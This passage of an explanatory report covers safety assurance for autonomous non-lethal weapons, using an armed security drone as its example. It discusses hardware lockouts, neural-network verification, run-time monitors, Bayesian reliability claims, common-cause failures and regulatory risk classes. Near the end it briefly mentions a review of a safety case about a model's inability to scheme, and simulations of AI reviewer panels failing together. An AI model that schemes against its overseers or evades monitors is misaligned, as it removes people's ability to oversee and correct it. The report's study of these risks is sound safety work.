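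A hardware lockout physically prevents a shot, for instance with a shutter across the barrel or a break in the firing circuit. Designers of fuzes, the devices that set off shells and bombs, have long experience with such locks. Until the First World War, most fuzes relied on one safety mechanism, and warheads were prone to going off by accident, according to *Proving Fuze Safety* (2024), an American presentation. The requirement for two independent "environments" began with fuzes of the Second World War. Under this requirement, a fuze can't arm until two safety features have each sensed a different physical condition of launch, such as acceleration and spin.

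Each feature has to sense the condition directly. *Fuze Safety Design Quiz*, a training presentation, gives the example of a missile's guidance computer that measures eight seconds of launch acceleration and then sends the fuze a signal. This does not qualify, because the fuze has not sensed the acceleration itself. By the same reasoning, a message from a drone's targeting software that the range is safe would not count as a lock, but a separate rangefinder wired straight to the firing circuit might.

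The chance that both locks fail depends heavily on whether their failures are independent. If each lock fails one time in 1,000 and the failures are independent, both fail one time in a million. But if 1% of each lock's failures come from something that disables both, such as water in a shared connector, both fail about 11 times in a million.

### How a proof about software works

In formal verification, an engineer states a property precisely, builds a mathematical model of the software and proves that no permitted input violates the property. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, write the task as

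∀*x* ∈ *X*: *ψ*(*f*(*x*))

Here *f* is the software, *X* is the set of permitted inputs and *ψ* is the property its output must have. A program called a verifier searches for a permitted input whose output lacks the property. It either finds one, called a counterexample, or proves that none exists.

Testing can't cover every possible input to even a fairly small program. Four sensor readings of 16 bits each have 2⁶⁴ possible combinations, and testing them all at a billion per second would take 585 years. A proof can cover every combination because it is derived from the program's logic.

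A useful property for a non-lethal system is that it never fires when the estimated range is below a limit:

∀*t*: *r̂*(*t*) < *r*ₗᵢₘ ⇒ ¬fire(*t*)

where *r̂*(*t*) is the estimated range at time *t*. If every firing command has to pass through one line of code that compares these two numbers, the proof is short.

However, the injury depends on the true range when the round leaves the barrel. Suppose the rangefinder is wrong by at most 0.5 metres, the round leaves 0.2 seconds after the measurement, and the drone and the person approach each other at no more than 10 metres a second. The person could then be 2.5 metres closer than the estimate. To guarantee a true range of at least 10 metres, the software has to refuse any shot with an estimate below 12.5 metres. This stronger guarantee depends on assumptions about the sensor, the delay and the closing speed, and nobody can prove those assumptions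 by examining the code.

Engineers also have to define the permitted inputs. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that for language models, proving a property for all inputs is tractable only if a symbolic rule can describe the set of inputs. The same difficulty arises with cameras. It is easy to write a rule that covers every range from 0 to 200 metres, but nobody can write one that covers every image containing a child, so engineers can't formally state, let alone prove, that the drone recognises every child.

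### Proofs about neural networks

The best-known early proofs about neural networks concerned ACAS Xu, a system that prevents unmanned aircraft from colliding. It originally used a huge table of rules, which engineers compressed by a factor of 1,000 into 45 small networks. Each network takes five measurements, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and recommends either no turn or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

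Each network has 300 ReLU nodes. A ReLU node outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so it has two cases. A verifier that tried every combination would have to check 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) developed an algorithm that checks both cases of a node only when it has to. They proved, for example, that the networks never report "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is close enough and on a collision course. Earlier specialised tools had handled only very small networks, such as ones with 10 to 20 hidden nodes. But the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

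Newer tools calculate bounds on what a network can output. In an example adapted from Vorobyov and Ilyushin, a tiny network takes two numbers between −1 and 1, calculates their sum and their difference, and adds the two results. Suppose a drone fires if the total exceeds 3. The total is twice the first number, so it can never exceed 2. But a tool that tracks each range separately finds only that the sum and the difference each lie between −2 and 2, so the total might reach 4. The tool can then split both input ranges at zero and check the four combinations separately. This lowers the highest bound to 3, which proves that the drone never fires. Such bounds are sometimes too loose to prove a true claim, but they never prove a false one if the tool has no bugs.

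Researchers compare such tools in an annual competition. Eight teams took part in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The 2026 report, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, finds that tools combining bounds with splitting did best in both years. ACAS Xu has become easy for them. Some of its properties originally took days to check, but in 2026 three tools settled all 186 questions with a limit of about two minutes each. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had these results on a selection of networks:

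| Network | Parameters | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with mostly two-valued weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Residual networks for small photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

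Size is not the main obstacle. The tool resolved every question about VGG16 but left 77 of 200 unresolved for transformers roughly 2,000 times smaller. The questions differed in difficulty, though. Some VGG16 questions allowed only a single pixel to change, while the transformer benchmark excluded cases that a simple method could settle. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions. But it gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on other benchmarks, and the transformer benchmark contains almost no false properties that could expose a faulty proof.

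Verifiers cannot yet handle larger models as a whole, so Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, analysed language models of up to about 2 billion parameters one layer at a time. Memory is one constraint. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that a single layer with 262,144 nodes and 4,096 inputs needs about 4 gigabytes for its weights alone.

Most of the image questions also concern a modest property called local robustness, meaning the classifier's answer stays correct when every pixel of a particular image changes by a tiny amount. Ladner and colleagues give figures for classifiers trained specifically to make such proofs possible. One classified 83.5% of small photographs correctly, but the winning tool could prove robustness for only 66.0% of all the photographs when each pixel could change by 2 steps on a 255-step scale. For a similar classifier trained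 for changes of 8 steps, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. A missing proof doesn't mean the classifier would fail, but proofs that cover two-thirds of the images can't show that a drone misidentifies someone only once in a million times.

### A simple monitor over a complex controller

Engineers can avoid having to verify the whole network by putting a simple, checked program between it and the weapon. This approach is called run-time assurance, and its best-known form is the Simplex architecture. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to let engineers test new controllers safely. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a high-performance controller *C*ₚ, a simpler high-assurance controller *C*ₐ and a decision module that switches between them. If *x* is the state of the system, the command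 is

*u* = *C*ₚ(*x*) if the decision module accepts it, and *C*ₐ(*x*) otherwise

For a sponge-round launcher, *C*ₚ could be a neural network that selects targets, and *C*ₐ could keep the launcher from firing. The engineers then have to prove only that the decision module and *C*ₐ are safe, however complicated the network is. Running two copies of the network would provide less protection, because both could share a design fault, as *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out about redundant computers generally.

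The monitor has to intervene while the backup can still prevent the accident. Suppose a drone flies towards a person at 10 metres a second, the monitor takes 0.2 seconds to react, and the drone can slow down by 5 metres a second every second. The drone travels 2 metres before the monitor reacts and another 10 while braking, so the monitor has to start intervening at least 12 metres from the person. If it waits until the drone is 5 metres away, the drone hits the person at about 8.4 metres a second. At the school drones' reported top speed of 50 mph, the same calculation gives a stopping distance of 54 metres, which is longer than many school corridors.

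A cautious monitor may prevent the drone from doing its job. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, explain that the complex controller's freedom depends on how accurately engineers can determine the region of states from which the backup can recover. If they underestimate this region, the monitor will override many safe actions. Jäger and colleagues enlarged the region for a mobile robot by switching between several backup controllers. In their tests, the robot stayed safe both when they deliberately introduced faults and when a controller trained by imitation was driving it.

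*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats this kind of monitoring as a practical complement to testing and proof, because realistic learned systems still cannot be completely verified. That seems right for a weapon, because not firing is usually a simple and safe backup. Monitoring works less well against identification errors, because a monitor that could reliably tell a child from an attacker would probably need a complex network of its own.

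### What a proof leaves open

A proof about estimated range does not show that the estimate is right. Suppose a man stands 4 metres from the drone, with a wall behind him 15 metres from the drone, and the rangefinder's narrow beam passes over his shoulder. The rangefinder measures 15 metres, and the targeting network requests a shot. The monitor allows the shot because 15 metres is above its minimum of 12.5, and the shot hits the man from 4 metres. The monitor's software did what the engineers had proved it would do, but the assumption that the rangefinder is never wrong by more than 0.5 metres was false.

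If the rangefinder had read 4 metres when the man was 15 metres away, the monitor would have blocked a permitted shot. That is safer for him, though perhaps not for the people the drone was protecting. A missing reading should also block the shot. A rangefinder stuck on a reading of 15 metres is more dangerous, because the reading looks normal.

Such errors are more likely to cause an unsafe shot if the network and the monitor share a sensor. Suppose the network requests a shot from too close in one engagement out of 1,000, and the rangefinder reads much too long equally often. If these errors are independent, the drone fires from too close once in a million engagements. But if both programs use the same rangefinder, and its long readings cause half of the bad requests, the drone fires from too close once in 2,000 engagements. A second sensor of a different kind would help. For example, an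 ultrasonic sensor has a wider beam and might detect the man whom the laser missed. The monitor could then use the shorter of the two readings, though it would also block more safe shots.

A system that never fires at ranges below 12.5 metres can still kill, even if its sensors are perfect. For example, a man on a ladder 20 metres away can fall and die after a shot that complies with the rule. Nobody can write "does not kill" as a formula about software, because a death also depends on the person and the surroundings. Engineers instead prove properties such as a minimum range or a maximum number of shots, and they need separate evidence that these limits prevent deaths.

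ACAS Xu is an example of the gap. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) examined whether the networks prevent collisions over a whole flight. They made generous assumptions, including perfect sensors, instant turns and another aircraft that flies straight. Starting from positions in which the aircraft were less than 500 feet apart, they worked backwards one second at a time to see whether the encounter could have begun with the aircraft more than ten nautical miles apart. They found such encounters, and confirmed that the original networks also let the aircraft collide. Many properties of the networks' single recommendations could be proved, but a series of recommendations could still end in a collision. Bak and Tran could prove safety only for a modified system that rounds its inputs, and only with tighter limits on the aircraft's speed.

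The hardware may also differ from the model. A proof that the software sends no firing command can't rule out firing if the relay is stuck in the firing position. If a worn valve makes the 30-gram round leave 10% faster, its energy rises from 54 to 65 joules without any change in the code. Computers also round numbers, whereas many verifiers reason about exact ones. Ladner and colleagues warn that a result very close to the limit can change with the details of how a computer runs the network.

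Verifiers can contain bugs too. In the 2026 competition, 8 of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or unsupported, including the winner, which gave one. In the long term, the organisers want tools to produce proofs that other software can check.

Proofs have a large advantage over field records when software changes. After each update, years of deployments without a death may no longer count as evidence, but engineers can rerun the proof for a small monitor, often within minutes.

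### Failing safely, and when stopping is dangerous

A fail-safe design ends up in a harmless state when something breaks. For a launcher, that usually means being unable to fire. If a spring holds the gas valve shut and only an electric current can open it, a power cut leaves the valve closed. Designers also have to account for stored energy, because a charged capacitor can still fire a weapon after the main power is lost. The American fuze standard *MIL-STD-1316E* requires electrically fired fuzes to get rid of their firing energy within 30 minutes of a failure.

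Disabling the weapon is nearly always safe for the person it is aimed at, but stopping the machine that carries it may not be. A drone that cuts its motors at 30 metres falls, creating the 590-joule hazard described earlier. A ground robot that freezes in a doorway could block the exit during a crush. A school drone that shuts down in front of a gunman can no longer hurt anyone itself, but it may leave students in danger if they stayed where they were because they expected it to stop him.

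The weapon and the platform therefore need separate responses to a fault. The drone could disconnect its launcher at once and then hover, return to its dock or descend slowly, depending on what still works. But a drone that has lost track of its position can't find the dock, hovering is safe only until the battery runs out, and a slow descent may end on a road.

An emergency stop can also add risk when nothing is wrong. Suppose a monitor cuts the motors in one deployment out of 1,000, usually because of a false alarm, and one fall in 1,000 kills somebody. These stops would cause one death per million deployments, as many as all the platform crashes in the illustrative drone's risk estimate. If engineers made the monitor sensitive enough to cut the motors ten times as often, the stops would cause ten deaths per million deployments. The change would save lives overall only if the extra stops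 prevented more than nine other deaths per million deployments.

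## Combining tests, simulation and proofs into one claim

Showing through trials alone that a system kills in at most one in a million deployments would take three million trial deployments without a death. Simulation can run that many, but extra runs don't correct an unrealistic simulator. A proof covers only a stated property of the software. A safety case combines trials, simulation and proofs by splitting the sequence leading to a death into events that are common enough to measure.

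Head strikes are one such event. In the illustrative figures, the drone fires in one deployment out of ten, and 2% of head strikes kill. To claim at most four such deaths per million deployments, the maker only has to show that at most 0.2% of engagements cause a head strike. By the 3/*n* rule, 1,500 staged engagements with a moving dummy and no head strike would be enough. Counting deaths alone would take 750,000 deployments without a death. But the claim now depends on the 2% figure, and on real intruders moving much as the dummy does.

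### A short safety case for the drone

The top claim could be that, at fenced industrial sites, the drone's fatality probability is at most ten in a million per deployment, with 95% confidence. That matches the British limit for members of the public if the same ten people share the risk at each site. The drone in the earlier examples, at 31 in a million, would exceed it. Suppose that its maker has since improved the aim and added software that holds fire near ledges and ladders. The case divides the limit among four causes of death:

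| Cause of death | Limit per million deployments | Evidence | Assumption | Strongest counter-evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head strikes | 4 | Staged engagements, simulated scatter, a proof that the monitor blocks shots at short measured ranges | 2% of head strikes kill | The proportion may be far higher among frail people |
| Falls | 4 | Staged tests near ledges and ladders | The cameras recognise places where a fall is dangerous | People have died after falling on level ground |
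| Drone crashes | 1 | Flight logs, parachute tests | Few people stand under the flight path | Emergency stops can themselves make the drone fall |
| Everything else | 1 | Hazard reviews, incident reports | The list of hazards is complete | Nobody can test how a real crowd panics |

The counter-evidence could invalidate the case. If 10% of head strikes killed, the first row alone would allow 20 deaths per million deployments, twice the limit for the whole drone. The last row is the hardest to support because it has to cover causes that nobody has listed. Safety engineers call a reason to doubt a claim a "defeater", and a recent approach called Assurance 2.0 calls for addressing defeaters explicitly (Salako and Muhammad, 2026, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*).

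Doubts about the rows also add up. If the maker shows each row at 95% confidence, the confidence that all four hold could be as low as 80%. To guarantee 95% overall, the maker has to show each row at 98.75%, which raises the number of staged engagements from 1,500 to about 2,200.

Makers of driverless cars already have standards for such arguments. As Salako and Muhammad explain, ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, while ISO 21448 deals with systems that work as designed but can't cope with a situation. A drone's safety case must cover both, because a drone can kill someone without malfunctioning. The newer ISO/PAS 8800 adapts the two standards to AI, and UL 4600 sets out how to examine the evidence for claims about autonomy.

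A narrow claim is easier to defend. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025) recommends that the case for a nuclear robot limit its safety claims to the autonomous parts, and that the robot use proven technology elsewhere. For robots on railways, it warns that human-operated systems can often manage trespassers better. This is a serious concern for a security drone, whose job is to deal with trespassers.

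### Conservative Bayesian inference

The maker has some evidence before any trial starts. For example, the monitor that blocks shots from too close is simple, engineers may have proved part of its code correct, and the maker may have built similar monitors before. The 3/*n* rule doesn't use this evidence. Bayesian inference includes it in a prior, which describes how likely each possible failure probability is before the trials, and then updates the prior with the results.

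Choosing the prior is the difficult part, because nobody can justify a complete curve of beliefs about a new machine. When the trials produce no failures, invented details of that curve can largely determine the answer. In conservative Bayesian inference, an engineer states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method finds the prior that fits those beliefs and gives the worst result.

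*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives an example in which an expert is 99% confident that a system fails in at most 5 of every 10,000 demands (occasions when it has to act). In the remaining 1% of cases, the system could fail every time, so the expected failure probability could be as high as about 1%. After only 50 demands without a failure, that upper limit falls to about 0.06%, because a system that always failed would have failed on the first demand.

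For the drone's monitor, let *θ* be the prior probability that it has no fault that could let a dangerous shot through. A trial is one request for a shot from too close, which the monitor should block. If the monitor has a fault, let *z* be its chance of failing in a trial. The engineer assumes nothing about *z*. After *n* trials without a failure, Bayes' theorem gives an expected failure probability of

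(1 − *θ*) *z* (1 − *z*)^*n* / [*θ* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *z*)^*n*]

The worst value of *z* is near 1/*n*, because the trials would almost certainly have exposed a fault with a large *z*, and a fault with a tiny *z* would hardly ever matter. Bishop and colleagues proved that spreading the belief over several values of *z* can't make the result worse.

Suppose that *θ* is 90% and *n* is 10,000. The worst *z* is then about 1.04 in 10,000, and a monitor with that fault would have a 35.4% chance of passing every trial. The formula gives

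0.1 × 0.000104 × 0.354 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.354) ≈ 0.0000039

or about 4 in a million. From the trials alone, the 95% upper bound is 3 in 10,000, or 300 in a million.

The earlier evidence improves the confidence bound by a factor of four. The factor of 76 comes from comparing an expected value with a confidence bound, which are different claims. The expected value is an average over what might be true. In this worst case, there is a 96% chance that the monitor never fails and a 4% chance that it fails about once in 9,600 requests. A bound is a value that the true probability is unlikely to exceed. To get a worst-case bound from the same prior, the engineer places all the doubt just above the bound, which gives a 95% bound of 75 in a million.

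The two bounds also differ in meaning, because a Bayesian 95% is a degree of belief in the claim, while a classical 95% is how often the procedure gives a correct bound. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, add that a prior chosen as the worst case for an expected value can give an optimistic bound, and a prior chosen as the worst case for a bound can give an optimistic expected value. Engineers therefore have to search for the worst-case prior again for each kind of claim.

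### When nobody can expect perfection

The calculation works for the monitor because a simple device might have no dangerous fault. Nobody could be 90% confident that the whole drone's fatality probability is zero, since even well-aimed rounds can kill. The calculation is also poorly suited to the targeting network. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) makes the same point about driverless cars, whose machine-learning software has a task too complex for anyone to expect it to be free of faults.

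For such systems, Zhao and colleagues replace perfection with an engineering goal. Suppose that a company is 90% confident, before road tests, that its cars cause at most a hundredth as many deaths per mile as human drivers. It would then need 69 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers, compared with 275 million under the classical calculation. If the company were only 10% confident at the start, it would need 476 million, so weak prior evidence can make the conservative method stricter than the classical one. The method can never show that the cars are safer than the original goal, however many miles they drive.

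Moving to new conditions removes much of the advantage. Suppose the company has driven its 69 million miles in one city and wants to make the same claim in another. If it is certain that the second city is no more dangerous for its cars than the first, it needs no further miles. If it is 99% sure, it needs about 19 million more, and if it is 80% sure, about 170 million. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives a smaller example. After 200 clean tests in the new conditions, the conservative confidence in the claim was 84%. Adding 1,000 clean tests from the old conditions raised it only to about 90%.

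Trials that partly repeat each other, like many deployments at one site, also weaken the result. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) finds that assuming independence can give the highest confidence that an engineer's beliefs allow. Without that assumption, the conservative confidence rises and eventually falls as tests without failures accumulate. A very long run without failures would also occur if the tests kept repeating the same easy case.

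Salako and Muhammad found that missing detail can also lead engineers to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when they try to use the data cautiously. They studied a safety monitor that either allows or overrides a car's next action. A log might record four errors without showing which were needless interventions and which were failures to intervene. A drone company should therefore record permissible shots that the monitor blocked separately from dangerous shots that it let through.

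### Where the 90% comes from

The result depends heavily on the prior. One crude way to justify a prior is the formula used earlier for software updates, under which *k* successes out of *k* give a probability of (*k* + 1)/(*k* + 2) that the next attempt will succeed. Here a success is an earlier monitor from the same developers that turned out to have no dangerous fault. After 10,000 clean trials, the worst cases are:

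| Prior confidence that there is no fault | Earlier fault-free monitors needed | Expected failures per million requests | 95% bound per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 28 | 294 |
| 90% | 8 | 3.9 | 75 |
| 99% | 98 | 0.37 | 0 |

A 50% prior probability that there is no fault hardly improves on the bound from the trials alone. If the prior is 99%, the bound is zero even before the trials, because the maker is already more than 95% confident that there is no fault. A regulator who looked only at that bound would overlook the remaining 1% chance of a fault, which could kill often, whereas the expected value includes it.

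A company making its first armed drone has no earlier monitors to cite, so the formula's 50% reflects ignorance rather than evidence. The company could argue from its inspections and proofs instead. Suppose that monitors of this size contain an average of 0.5 dangerous faults before these checks, which remove 80% of them. An average of 0.1 faults would remain, which gives about a 90% chance of none if faults occur independently. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) points out that both kinds of argument have the same weakness, because nobody can be certain that past products had no faults, only that they ran for a long time without a known failure.

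The number of past products matters more than how long each one ran. *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which an assessor starts with a 5% doubt that a development process produces perfect software at least 90% of the time. Clean records from ten earlier products reduce the doubt to 2.1%, and records from fifty reduce it to 0.05%. Few companies have fifty comparable products. The products have to be similar, ideally with the same team, methods and working conditions, so a record of reliable camera drones would provide little evidence about a monitor for a weapon.

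A single failure invalidates the argument, because a monitor that has let one dangerous shot through cannot be free of faults. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as an advantage. The usual response is to withdraw and repair the product, and the repaired version needs a new prior.

### Safeguards that fail together

Safety cases often multiply the failure rates of two safeguards to estimate how often both will fail. In the earlier examples of the hardware locks and the shared rangefinder, this estimate was far too low because one cause could defeat both safeguards.

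The beta-factor model, widely used in industry, assumes that a share *β* of each safeguard's failures comes from a cause that defeats both. If each fails with probability *p*, both fail with a probability of about

((1 − *β*)*p*)² + *βp*

Field data suggest that the *β* of 1% used for the hardware locks was optimistic. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015), a study for the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance reports from six oil and gas installations. It recommended a *β* of 11% to 20% for valves, detectors and other safety equipment, where an industry handbook had assumed 5% to 7%. The values varied greatly between installations.

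Software may be worse. In a worked example for a nuclear reactor's protection system, *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (2022) puts the share at 4.5% for one group of hardware and 43% for software. Those figures come from scoring the design on matters such as separation and testing, not from counting failures. If each safeguard fails in one engagement out of 1,000, the choice of share changes the answer greatly:

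| Share of failures with a common cause | Both safeguards fail, per million engagements |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 5% | 51 |
| 15% | 151 |
| 43% | 430 |

If 15% of each safeguard's failures come from a common cause, that cause accounts for nearly all the cases in which both fail. If engineers made each safeguard ten times as reliable but the share stayed at 15%, both would still fail together in 15 of every million engagements, whereas multiplying their failure rates would give one in 100 million. Separate sensors, power supplies and maintenance crews could reduce the risk more than further improvements to either safeguard.

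Two safeguards can fail together even if they share no parts, because some situations are difficult for both. Suppose 1% of engagements take place in fog, where the targeting network and the monitor each fail 10% of the time, and neither fails in clear weather. Each then fails in one of every 1,000 engagements overall. If their failures in fog are independent, both fail in 1% × 10% × 10% of engagements, or one in 10,000. That is 100 times the one in a million obtained by multiplying their overall failure rates. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) uses such differences in difficulty to explain why programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same inputs.

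They also found a case where multiplication is justified. If one safeguard is simple enough that it might be perfect, engineers can multiply the other's failure rate by the probability that the simple one is not perfect. If the network requests a shot from too close in one engagement in 1,000, and the monitor has a 10% chance of being faulty, the drone fires from too close in at most one engagement in 10,000. This figure is cautious because it assumes that a faulty monitor fails whenever the network does. But "perfect" has to cover the monitor's sensors as well as its code. Littlewood and Rushby cite a 2008 Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, caused by a poor algorithm for filtering sensor data that had no independent backup.

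Adding more networks and letting them vote would not solve the problem if they all used the same camera. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) reports simulations of a panel of three AI reviewers in which two wrong votes were enough to decide the outcome. The panel failed on 0.4% of unsafe tasks, but on 99.6% when a shared fault corrupted what the reviewers observed. The fault was switched on deliberately, so the simulations do not show how often such faults occur.

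### Doubt about the argument itself

Everything so far assumes that the safety case is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability applies only if the argument behind it contains no serious mistake. If *X* is the accident and *A* means that the argument is sound, then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*)

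Suppose a report gives the chance of an accident as one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of an accident if it is flawed. The total chance of an accident is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. The argument can't support one in a billion by itself. That would also take separate evidence that the risk is below about one in a million even if the argument is wrong.

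A one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if they all received the scrutiny that the top ones do. They also cite studies in which hospital staff got 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong. Another study they cite found errors in about 11% of statistical results sampled from two leading journals. Mistakes can lie in the theory, in the model based on it or in the calculations. For the drone, these might be a wrong theory of how blows kill, a simulator that leaves out ladders and a spreadsheet error.

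Ord and colleagues tested their approach on fears that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, might cause a global catastrophe. The collider also provides a more ordinary example of a mistaken estimate. In September 2008 an electrical fault released several tonnes of helium into its tunnel. An earlier risk analysis had considered a helium leak, but the flow was well above its "maximum credible incident", according to Sakharov (2026) in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*.

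When a risk estimate is close to zero, nearly every alternative is higher, so a mistake is more likely to have made it too low than too high. For moderate risks, the mistake could just as well have gone either way. Doubt about the argument therefore matters much more when the claimed risk is very small. Suppose that the drone's safety case has a 5% chance of being wrong, and that the true figure would then be the original 31 deaths per million deployments. If the claimed figure is ten per million, the doubt raises the estimate to 11. If it is 0.1 per million, or one in ten million, the doubt raises the estimate to 1.6 per million, which is 16 times the claim.

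A second argument helps if it is independent of the first. If two independent arguments for a rate of 0.1 deaths per million each had a 5% chance of being wrong, both would be wrong only 0.25% of the time, and the estimate would fall from 1.6 deaths per million to about 0.18. But two arguments that use the same injury model or the same list of hazards can both be wrong for the same reason, just as two safeguards can fail for the same reason.

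### Confirmation bias and independent review

The company that builds a weapon usually writes the weapon's safety case and wants a favourable conclusion. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes building a safety case as "an example of motivated reasoning". Confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, might lead a drone maker to stage hundreds of test engagements in good light and only a few in rain. A column for counter-evidence gives little protection against this bias if the maker decides what goes into it.

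The usual reply is independent review. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an attempt to review Google DeepMind's safety case that a model was unable to scheme, meaning to pursue its own goals while hiding them from its overseers. The external reviewers found "important gaps and shortcomings", which they attributed to the state of the field rather than to Google DeepMind alone. They also worried that published criticism might discourage other developers from sharing their safety cases.

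Britain's nuclear industry has more experience of such reviews. In the early 1990s, the plan for the Sizewell B reactor required its software-based protection system to fail at most once in 10,000 demands. Bishop and colleagues describe how experts could not agree on whether the evidence supported this figure. A review of the whole plant's safety case found that one failure in 1,000 demands would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system could support a stronger claim. Extensive tests after the reactor was licensed supported the weaker figure with high confidence. The industry's safety principles now require a team independent of the supplier to check the finished software, and they also require an independent assessment of the test programme.

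Stating the inputs as numbers helps a regulator and a company find out where they disagree. In an example by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, they differ modestly on three inputs and by a factor of about ten on a fourth. The company's figures imply a 0.05% doubt about its development process, while the regulator's imply 11%. They could then concentrate on the fourth input, since the smaller disagreements had little effect. But reviewers who use only the company's simulator and list of hazards will tend to miss whatever the company missed, so they should also design some of the tests themselves.

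## How risk categories should treat systems not yet shown to be safe

A regulator usually has to classify a new weapon before anybody knows how often it kills. Suppose a maker wants to sell the illustrative security drone, which fires sponge rounds at intruders. It kills somebody in about 31 of every million deployments, but neither the maker nor the regulator knows that yet. Until they do, how much the drone may fly depends on how dangerous the regulator assumes an unproven system to be.

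### Four rules applied to one drone

An intent rule classifies the drone by what its designers meant it to do. They meant it to stop people without killing them, so it counts as non-lethal from the first day. American policy on non-lethal weapons tends to follow this rule. Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, partly follows it too. In *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*, he proposes five risk levels for military AI, based partly on whether a weapon is lethal and whether its purpose is mainly offensive or defensive. Purely defensive autonomous systems would normally be "medium risk", and a drone that guards a site with sponge rounds probably would be too. Shanahan would still require rigorous testing at that level, but he gives no fatality probability that the tests have to rule out.

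A capability rule asks whether the drone can kill. It can, so it counts as lethal however rarely it does so.

Under a proof rule, the drone counts as lethal until its maker shows that the fatality probability is below a stated bound. Here the bound is one in 100,000 per deployment at 95% confidence, the same as in the earlier safety case. A trial rule adds a middle category that lets the maker deploy the drone a limited number of times while gathering evidence.

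| Rule | Class on the first day | Use permitted in the first year | Evidence that would change the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Non-lethal | All 100,000 deployments, with about three deaths | None |
| Capability | Lethal | Whatever the law allows for lethal autonomous weapons, perhaps nothing | Only proof that the drone cannot kill |
| Proof | Lethal | The same as under the capability rule | A bound of one in 100,000 or less |
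| Trial | Trial | 1,000 deployments, with a 3% chance of a death, then more in stages | The same bound, or a death during the trial |

The proof rule gives the maker a reason to measure and reduce the risk, which neither of the first two rules does. But it can also keep a drone classed as lethal even if the drone meets the bound. Supporting the bound from field use alone would take 300,000 deployments without a death, and the maker can't make those deployments while the drone counts as lethal. The maker would have to rely entirely on staged tests, simulation and argument.

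The trial rule avoids that problem. Like the sequential test described earlier, a trial that stopped at the first death would almost certainly show that the illustrative drone is unsafe, usually with only one person killed. Under the intent rule, the drone would continue to kill people every year.

Companies can abuse a trial category, though. If 50 companies each ran a trial of an equally dangerous drone, about 50 people would die before the regulator had stopped them all. A company might also choose to stay in the trial category indefinitely. The regulator would therefore have to limit the total number of trial deployments across all companies, set an expiry date for trials, and admit only drones with an independently reviewed safety case. With those limits, the best arrangement is probably a proof rule as the default, with trials as the route out of it.

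### Who should carry the burden of proof

The proof rule requires the developer to show that a system is safe, while the intent rule leaves others to show that it is dangerous. Wasil and colleagues argue for the proof rule for advanced AI and point out that other industries already use it. Designers of American nuclear reactors, for example, must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years. Regulators require evidence that even some consumer goods, such as cribs, are safe.

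Wasil and colleagues also quote the physicist Richard Feynman on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had seen hot gas damage the shuttle's seals on earlier flights, which had all returned safely. Feynman wrote that the lack of a catastrophe on those flights was "no guarantee that it will not the next time", unless engineers completely understood the danger. Similarly, if a drone has hit several people on the head without killing any of them, that doesn't guarantee it won't kill the next person it hits.

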